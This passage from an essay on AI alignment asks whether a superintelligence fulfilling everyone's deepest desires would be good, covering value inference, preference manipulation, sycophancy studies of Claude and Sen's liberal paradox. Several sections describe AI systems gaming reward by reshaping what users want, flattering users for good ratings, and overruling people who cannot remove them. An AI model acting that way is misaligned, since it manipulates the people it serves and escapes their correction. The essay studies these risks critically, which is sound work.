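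A third difficulty is that people might not recognise their idealised selves. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Once Fred had learned enough to design one, he would have rejected many of the beliefs he grew up with, and Yudkowsky himself asks whether today's Fred would recognise that later self. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Even if learning would turn the first into the second, it would be odd to give the hunter-gatherer a computer and tell him he had always wanted one.

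Railton's version handles this example fairly well, because the computer scientist may love mathematics and still want the hunter-gatherer to have good hunting. It explains less well why the hunter-gatherer should trust advice from someone so unlike him. Giving less weight to distant results, as Yudkowsky suggests, helps with that problem, but it also means ignoring some of what a wiser person would know.

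The charge of paternalism is more serious. An AI that acts on idealised desires can overrule Daniel and tell him that it is only doing what he really wants. Yudkowsky recognised this danger when humans overrule one another. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering. In his later essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes himself as strongly individualistic and says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. But he would not apply the rule about friends to a superintelligence. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him an obedient genie that would warn him a wish was fatal and then grant it.

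Supporters of idealised desires can reply that many people want to run their own lives, and would want this even more if they were better informed. Daniel may want to give up gambling by his own efforts. If so, removing his craving overnight would frustrate an idealised desire, and the AI should offer help and wait. But on this view the AI could still take over the life of someone whose idealised self would happily let it, even if the actual person was shouting at it to stop. People could act together in the removable case if the AI overruled them too often, whereas in the base case their protests would matter only if the AI's calculation counted them.

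### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal desires

All of these accounts assume that the AI can find out what Daniel wants. An obvious method is to watch him. AI researchers have developed a technique for this called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can never determine what an agent's goals are.

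One model describes a person as two parts. A reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each possible act in each situation. A planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

Suppose Daniel can bet or go home on Friday, and he bets. He might be a rational planner who picks the option with the higher reward, where betting is worth 1 to him and going home is worth 0. Or he might be an anti-rational planner who always picks the option with the lower reward, where betting is worth −1 and going home is worth 0. Both explanations fit his choice, though he likes gambling in the first and dislikes it in the second.

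The same trick works for any person, however complicated. The reversed planner −p flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward gives −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Daniel's whole week therefore has at least five explanations.

| What Daniel wants | How he chooses | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop gambling | Picks the better option on Monday and the worse one on Friday | Gives away his card | Bets |
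| To keep gambling | Picks the worse option on Monday and the better one on Friday | Gives away his card | Bets |
| To do exactly what he does | Always picks the best option | Gives away his card | Bets |
| To avoid exactly what he does | Always picks the worst option | Gives away his card | Bets |
| Nothing at all | Follows fixed habits | Gives away his card | Bets |

His sister would give the first explanation. An AI that believed the second would buy him chips and return his card. Watching him for longer wouldn't help the AI choose between the explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it can already predict everything he will do. His words don't settle it either if the AI treats them as more behaviour, since a man who always chose the worst way to get what he wanted might say "I want to stop" because he wanted to go on.

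The AI can't avoid loss by compromising. Suppose closing the casino is worth 1 if Daniel wants to stop and −1 if he doesn't, and leaving it open has the opposite values. The wrong decision loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whether or not he wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the AI does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

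### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference might seem to rule out the explanation in which Daniel always picks the worst option, because it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation.

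Any explanation of Daniel's week must contain enough information to generate his behaviour. The explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does needs little more. A programmer could add one line to a description of his behaviour, giving a reward of 1 to whatever he does. The always-worst and fixed-habit explanations are almost as short. His sister's explanation is much longer because it must also specify his weaknesses, such as how strong the temptation is at different hours and why it affects him at roulette but not when he passes a lottery kiosk. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the explanations from which we learn nothing about what would help him.

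It also fails to distinguish his sister's explanation from its mirror image, in which he wants to keep gambling. The programs for the two explanations differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost the same length.

The first of these results is less secure than the second. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer rests on informal arguments, so Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The mirror-image result requires only a language in which reversing a sign adds little to a program's length, which is true of any ordinary language.

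People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that we could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. Most of us assume, for example, that people are at least trying to get what they want. An AI would need some normative assumptions too.

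A superintelligence could also look inside Daniel's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to please him by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. She makes the same choice either way, but someone who could read her calculations could tell which explanation was right. A scan might show whether Daniel's bets depend on a belief that he is due a win. But the AI would first have to know which brain activity represents winning and which represents wanting, which again requires interpretation.

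### Later answers to the inference problem

Shah and colleagues looked for modest assumptions that would be enough to infer what a person wants. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the AI already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested the method on simulated agents with human-like biases moving around a simple grid. Learning how an agent planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that did the learning planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

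In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) got much better results by training a program on many examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it. The program scored close to the maximum on an existing test and worked even from very poor demonstrations of robotics tasks. But the people it serves must behave like those in the training examples. To use it for Daniel, someone would have to collect cases of gamblers and label each with what the gambler really wanted, so they would have to answer the philosophical question before training the program.

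*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. This explains many mistakes without treating them as wishes, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Daniel's Monday plan would then count for more than his Friday bet. The assumption also makes it very unlikely that Daniel is anti-rational. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a generous one that most people would probably accept.

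An AI could also act cautiously without resolving the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that an AI should consider every reward function that fits the evidence and choose whatever does best in the worst case. This works well if the remaining candidates are fairly similar. But if Daniel loves gambling under one candidate and hates it under another, the worst case is bad whatever the AI does.

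Research in other settings has found the same obstacle. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists can't recover both rewards and beliefs from choices without further restrictions. Daniel may love betting and know the odds, or he may care only about money and think he will win. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that we can't separate what people value from what they notice or do by default using only their comparisons between options. Daniel might gamble partly because the casino is on his way home. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or using a larger model would not help.

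*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know about someone learning from experience is that their choices approach the best ones over time, we can work out their favourite act in each situation but not how they rank the others. Some biases make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whichever reward it prefers, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing its preference.

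The impossibility result is therefore less damaging to the full-satisfaction scenario than it first appears. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that an AI relying on a passive record can be wrong at least half the time, but notes that reliable statements of preference, experiments and justified assumptions can each resolve the ambiguity. The AI in the scenario can ask Daniel questions, offer him a month away from the casino and see how he feels afterwards. It still has to assume that his answers are mostly sincere and that his later regret is a sign of a mistake. Those assumptions are very plausible, but they are partly about values, so a superintelligence can't reach them through better prediction alone.

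### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all, even if it could identify them perfectly. One reason is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither country without thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, a small payment to move to one of them should make the person prefer it, but often it wouldn't.

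An AI that gives every outcome a single score has to rank the two countries anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how such scoring also distorts inferences about what people want. A fully rational person who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the scoring then makes her look irrational. There may be no answer to what she most deeply wants, and an AI that supplied one would be making the choice for her.

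Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with the situation and as people learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with an AI also helps to form preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods lock in human judgements from the time of data collection, although users keep changing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers, gives every rating the same status, although some ratings express deep moral commitments and others passing tastes.

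Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to meet the standards of its social role, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher, rather than satisfy preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would not be certain it knew what Daniel wanted. It would take his values more seriously than his immediate requests, so it might remind him on Friday of what he said on Monday. If he faced a choice between incomparable options, it would help him understand them without steering him towards one. It would not manipulate him or help him harm other people.

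*Positive Alignment* (2026) adopts this view and accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override what a person prefers. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but finds negotiation too permissive, because people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. It proposes fixed minimum standards that no AI may violate, which would rule out many things people want. These would prevent some terrible agreements, but people would still have to agree on them, or someone would have to impose them.

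The role-based proposal doesn't entirely avoid the earlier questions, since an assistant needs some idea of what is good for Daniel to help him. But it gives the assistant something to do when what is good for him is unclear, whereas an instruction to fulfil his deepest desire is useless until someone has identified that desire.

The proposal would replace the single AI in the full-satisfaction scenario with many systems, each following standards suited to its work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that one AI optimising everyone's preferences would face impossible calculations, that no developer would have an incentive to build it, and that it would concentrate immense power. Assuming that someone has built the AI and that it works, as the scenario does, removes the objection about incentives and part of the objection about calculation. The objection about incommensurable values remains, as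 does the claim that a good assistant shouldn't try to optimise a person's life.

Negotiated standards fit the removable case best, because people there can revise and enforce them. In the base case, people could negotiate only as long as the AI chose to listen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow an AI to follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to, which the AI in the base case could do without asking anyone. But it would then have to work out what people would agree to under suitable conditions, which raises the same difficulties about information, order of reflection and paternalism as working out what Daniel would want.

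## Desires the AI has itself shaped

An AI can satisfy people's desires by changing the world or by changing the desires themselves. Lena, a hypothetical retired teacher, wants to swim again in the lake of her childhood, which dried up decades ago. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for fully satisfying her and loses points for the resources it uses. It would lose 60 points by refilling the lake, but only 2 by talking with her in a friendly way for a few months until she would rather walk in the hills. Changing what Lena wants scores 98 and refilling the lake scores 40, so the AI changes what she wants.

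Judged by the score, nothing has gone wrong, because Lena ends up with exactly what she most wants. The full-satisfaction scenario also leaves open where people's deepest wants come from. A superintelligence might have the resources to refill every lake, but people with modest, predictable desires would still be easier to satisfy.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

People sometimes reshape their own desires. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that have changed to fit a person's options. Elster meant a change that people don't notice and that spares them the pain of wanting what they can't have. He distinguished it from learning by experience and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did. If the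 fox wants the grapes again when somebody lowers the branch, he had only adapted, whereas a fox that had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still leave them alone.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how deprived people are doing, because someone who has been poor or subordinate all her life may learn to be content with very little. He cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only about one in forty described her health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of widowers. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than men earned. She didn't protest, because she saw no prospect of change. Nussbaum concluded that we should ask what people are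 able to do and be, not just whether they are satisfied.

In the base case, people's desires could adapt without the AI doing anything to them. A man who badly wants humans to govern themselves learns that they never will, and over the years he stops minding. His desire is no longer frustrated, but only because he has given it up.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, fears that a benevolent AI would reduce everyone to a condition like conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't manage alone. Once the AI decides better than people do, he argues, they have no reason to decide for themselves and get worse results, so they gradually lose the ability. Some might reply that people would be happy, but Krook answers that slave owners in the American South said the same of their slaves. He holds that no captive is truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who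 escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest.

Douglass's remark shows that the owners were wrong about how the slaves felt. An AI that knew people's deepest wants would not make that mistake, so the remark doesn't apply to people who really are content. Sen's widows are a closer comparison, but their case is persuasive largely because we can see what they lacked, such as food and medical care. People in the base case have both. They may have adapted to having no say in who rules them, but whether that is a deprivation is part of the dispute.

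Some adaptation is also healthy. A dancer who loses the use of her legs may come to love composing, and few people would call her new life second-rate just because she hadn't planned it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them.

### What makes a change legitimate

Lena might come to prefer the hills in several ways. She might adapt because nobody was ever going to refill the lake. The AI might manipulate her by suggesting a walk whenever she felt lonely and mentioning the lake's mosquitoes whenever she was tired. It might educate her by explaining that refilling the lake would drown the orchards people have planted there since. Or she might grow, as people do when they fall in love or have grandchildren and find that they no longer care about an old wish. She ends up with the same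 desire in every case, and the AI is counted as fully successful for satisfying it.

One way to tell these changes apart is to ask whether the person consented beforehand. This works well for a smoker who asks for help in losing the craving, but less well for Alice, an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice is ill and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If her earlier consent is decisive, she can never change her mind. People also can't consent beforehand to the changes that matter most, since no child can agree to the upbringing that will form her tastes.

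Another test is whether Alice endorses the change afterwards, but her approval alone can't show that she wasn't manipulated. The more completely someone manipulates us, the more likely we are to approve of the result. Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She now endorses what it did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

The remaining approach is to examine the process, asking whether the AI told Lena the truth, whether it gave her reasons or exploited her moods, and whether she could have resisted. These questions separate the talk about orchards from the well-timed invitations. But honesty is a weak safeguard against a superintelligence, which could choose from thousands of true facts the twenty that would persuade her to go to the hills. A stricter test is whether it would have told her the same things if they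 had made her want something more expensive. This seems the most promising test, but someone would have to be able to check the AI's reasons, and in the base case nobody could stop the AI if it failed the test.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically. Their reward function, which scores what the AI does, depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Standard training methods instead assume that a person has a single fixed reward function. At each step, the world is in a state s and the AI takes an action a, which can change both the world and the person. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone in cognitive state θ gives to the step from s to s′. A person can therefore judge the same step terrible beforehand and excellent afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous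 if no way of acting is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI has ten days. If each day counts as Bob rates it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 + (9 × 100) = 800, so the AI converts him. If only his original ratings count, the same ten days score −1,000 and the AI leaves him alone. If only his final ratings count, they score +1,000, and the AI would convert him even if it had only one day.

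Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that such an AI could have.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI accepts some early displeasure to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI entrenches early views, and may still push people into lives they come to hate |
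| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people develop better desires, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the natural course of their desires unchanged | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI still uses tricks that work at once, and can't plan |
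| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | The AI may act only if none of them would prefer it to do nothing |

Optimising initial reward resembles getting consent beforehand, and it protects Bob as long as he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him one, and draw him back if he stops believing. The AI can also change desires it was supposed to ignore. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes one, and keeps encouraging him even though he then hates it and rates each further step at −10.

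Final reward resembles endorsement afterwards and has the same weakness that Alice's case shows. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a good rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

Making an AI look only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that recommends articles may offer clickbait if it considers only the next click, whereas a longer view would account for readers coming to distrust it. But a longer view also gives an AI more time to benefit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the switch allows a higher average reward per step than the AI could ever achieve without it, an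 AI maximising real-time reward will always make the switch, given a long enough future. Suppose changing Lena caused distress that counted as a loss of 100 points, then gained 1 point a day. The gains would make up for the loss after 100 days. The scenario's AI serves people for as long as they exist, so almost any lasting gain would eventually outweigh the initial loss.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the safest of the eight. The AI must choose an option that every self the person could become would judge at least as good as inaction. Among those options, it should choose one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the only permitted option is to do nothing. An AI held to this standard could still cure Lena's toothache, but it would have to stay out of most decisions on which her possible selves disagree. Carroll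 and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution. Designers have to choose between a very cautious AI and one that relies on contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

Several of the objectives also require a comparison with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is hard to define in practice. For a woman born five hundred years into the base case, it is hardly possible, because the AI has shaped the schools, the towns and the people who brought her up, so her desires have no natural course for it to respect.

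The model also leaves out how a person's preferences were changed, which most of us care about. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If Bob hates his first piano lesson (−100) but loves every later one (+100), most people would be glad that his teacher persisted. The numbers are the same as before, so the difference must lie in something they don't measure, such as how the teacher won him over. This is a good reason to judge the process as well as how satisfied each self is. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a reward function also rate the change from one set of preferences to another, which their model doesn't allow.

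### Losing agency to an AI that does as people intend

The AI that shapes Lena's desires is pursuing a score. A year before Carroll and colleagues, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI could erode people's agency even if it was truthful, never coerced anyone and sought no power for itself. They define agency as the capacity to act effectively, which requires predicting the results of one's actions and being able to change the world.

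They argue that human intentions have causes, including genes, upbringing, culture and now AI. An AI tasked with fulfilling intentions can therefore do so by influencing them, and people with fewer options and simpler goals are easier to serve. Evolution has given us no protection against this, because we can still feel in control after we have lost it. They conclude that an AI should evaluate its effect on people's future agency separately from how well it does what they want, and should treat a loss of agency as a harm in itself.

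Mitelut and colleagues simulated an AI that recommends actions to simple agents that learn from experience. Even chance biases in its recommendations could grow. For example, if the AI recommends one café slightly more often, a person goes there more, gets to like it and gives the AI more evidence that she prefers it, while the other cafés drop out of consideration. When the AI could also affect the agents' values, it could change their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The researchers suggest fixed limits on how far an AI may influence values.

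The simulations show that such drift is possible, but the agents are far simpler than people, who get bored with cafés and have friends who recommend others. The proposed remedy could also leave people relying on an AI's judgement to protect them from dependence on AI. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, not humans, will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, because only AI systems will be able to predict the long-term effects.

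Researchers have since approached these worries in other ways. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment should take account of the psychological relationship that develops between people and their assistants. Sturgeon and colleagues built a benchmark that measures how often assistants support human agency. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who cite both in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for signs of harm in real conversations.

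### What present assistants do to people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition concerns individuals' control over their own lives rather than humanity's control over its future. What someone values is rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm users' beliefs that the government is stalking them, declare that their partners are narcissists, or write love messages that they send word for word.

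Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

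They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't fit their values, and these users often showed signs of regret. Some had sent messages it drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, the share was above average, and most of them went on believing it. This is strong evidence against treating a change as legitimate because the person endorses it afterwards.

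A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a short summary of the study, objected that the rates were so low that misclassified conversations might account for all of them. The objection has some force because Claude models classified the conversations. Over 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that doesn't show how many of the conversations they marked as severe really were. If they wrongly marked even a few ordinary chats per thousand as severe, these would outnumber the true cases. The exact rates therefore deserve less confidence than the large differences between subjects. The study also looked at each conversation in isolation and covered only Claude. Among rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the assistant changed or the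 people rating it did.

Later models may do better. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what to do in their personal lives in about 6 per cent of a sample of conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 per cent of these conversations. The figure was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't be sure that the new training caused the improvement. Less flattery should still mean that assistants confirm fewer delusions, though an assistant could stop flattering people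 and continue to steer them.

In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text that the same models had helped to produce. The chatbots had instructions to support people's reasoning without recommending a decision or promoting any value. Even so, those who chatted gave more weight afterwards to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones. The shift was small to medium and had almost vanished by the next task, so it was not a lasting change in people's values. But if a chatbot can shift people's priorities without being told to, it will be hard to identify a neutral way for a far more capable AI to help someone think.

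Telling people what is happening doesn't seem to help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label, and found that the labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how far it swayed them. This makes consent beforehand a weaker safeguard, because people who knowingly accept an influence may be no better able to resist it. They may also not want to resist it. In experiments summarised in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated these chatbots' answers more highly.

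However, influence is not always harmful. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, yet on average, talking to it made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence. A person whose views shift towards the truth has gained something, even if the chatbot also flattered her.

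Using an assistant can also change how much people want to use one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people choose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared even among people who had asked for a human. In a further study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) also felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and thought it more competent.

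Perhaps these people discovered that the AI was good at listening, which would be ordinary learning from experience. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests a less welcome explanation, that human company comes to seem worse by comparison. Both explanations matter in the case where people can remove the AI. They would have to want to use that power, and they might want to less with every year of excellent service, even if the AI never tried to influence the vote.

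## Desires that cannot all be met

The simple argument that the full-satisfaction scenario is a utopia depends on the AI fulfilling everyone's desires. But the scenario makes an exception for desires that cannot logically be fulfilled together. This exception hardly matters if such desires are rare, but if they include much of what people care about most, even a perfect AI must disappoint many people, and someone has to decide which ones.

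### What abundance can settle

Many conflicts are over scarce things. Two families who need the same drug stop competing once the AI can make more of it. It can sometimes even copy places. If two people each want to live alone beside a lake, it can dig a second one.

If two people each want the lake where they grew up for themselves, creating a second lake will not satisfy them both. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* notes that land would still be limited in a world with superintelligence, and that even space exploration would not make it infinite. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, argues that energy would also be finite, even if our descendants used 99.99 per cent of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light.

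Ordinary wants would never exhaust that supply, but a wish for many descendants could. If today's population of eight billion doubled every century, it would reach about 10<sup>40</sup> in ten thousand years, and those people would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way. The post predicts that fast-reproducing lineages, once they appear, will compete for whatever is left. The AI in the scenario has no rivals and could prevent this, but only by refusing some people the families they want.

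Other desires would conflict even if resources were unlimited. Suppose Mara and Jonas each want above all to be the best violinist in the world. The AI can teach them both to play better than anyone alive today, but they can't both be the best. Being the best is a positional good, which people value for how it compares with what others have. More modest ambitions can be positional too. If everyone wants to be richer than most other people, at most half of them can succeed. The AI could organise more contests so that more people could win something, but this wouldn't help those who want to win the contest everyone else is trying to win.

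Love can cause a similar problem. Tom wants Anna to love him, but she loves Ben and wants to go on loving him. The AI could introduce Tom to someone else, or even create a woman exactly like Anna who adored him, but he wants Anna. If it changed Anna's feelings, it would sacrifice her wishes and Ben's to Tom's.

People also have desires about how others live. A cruel man may want his former employer to suffer. An AI that followed idealised desires might ignore that wish, because he might not have it if he thought more clearly. But a father may deeply want his daughter to keep the family's religion while she deeply wants to leave it, and they may both have thought carefully and still disagree.

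### Sen's liberal paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that two very modest principles can conflict when people have desires about each other's lives. The first, the weak Pareto principle, is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The second is that each person should have the final say over some personal matters, such as what they read.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains Sen's example. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of the sexually explicit novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude doesn't want to read it, but would be even more upset if Lewd enjoyed it. Lewd wants to read it, but would get even more pleasure from the thought of a shocked Prude having to read it. They rank the three possible outcomes as follows.

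| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's ranking | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd's ranking | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The two principles together lead to a contradiction:

1. Both people prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, it is better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, only Lewd's own reading is at stake, and Lewd wants to read. So it is better for Lewd to read it than for nobody to.
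3. If the choice is between nobody reading it and Prude reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake, and Prude doesn't want to read. So it is better for nobody to read it than for Prude to.

Prude reading is therefore better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading. This ranking is circular, so whichever outcome an AI chose, another would be better according to one of the principles.

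A superintelligence could easily print a second copy so that both people could read the book. That would add a fourth outcome but leave the three comparisons unchanged, so the circle would remain.

| Who reads the book | Prude's desires that come true | Lewd's desires that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both | Neither |
| Only Prude | The one about Lewd | The one about Prude |
| Only Lewd | The one about Prude's own reading | The one about Lewd's own reading |
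| Both | Neither | Both |

No outcome gives both people everything they want. A different account of freedom may not help. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

Nozick's solution was to put rights first. People exercise their rights as they choose, and society may use a ranking like Sen's only to decide what those choices leave open. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights. Prude could then agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to.

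Sen objected that Lewd might be unable to make sure that Prude really read the book. A superintelligence could make sure, but only by supervising Prude's reading. Sen also pointed out that Lewd or Prude might refuse the deal out of respect for personal liberty. Chang replies that in that case they no longer both prefer, all things considered, that Prude read the book, so the Pareto principle doesn't require it.

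Trade could settle some much larger disagreements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise, as humanity's most likely route to a mostly great future. If one group cares mainly about the Earth and another about distant galaxies, each can have nearly everything it wants. Trade works less well for Mara and Jonas, who want the same title, or for Prude and Lewd, who must each give up something even under Gibbard's contract.

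An AI that serves everyone "as far as logic allows" therefore needs a rule about who gives way. Nozick and Gibbard propose different rules, and the instruction to satisfy people's desires doesn't determine which one the AI should follow. People who disliked the AI's rule could change it in the removable case, but in the base case they could only try to persuade the AI to change it.

### Leaving out desires about other people's lives

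The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count, a rule that would remove many of these conflicts. Personal preferences concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, while external preferences concern what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black applicants may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

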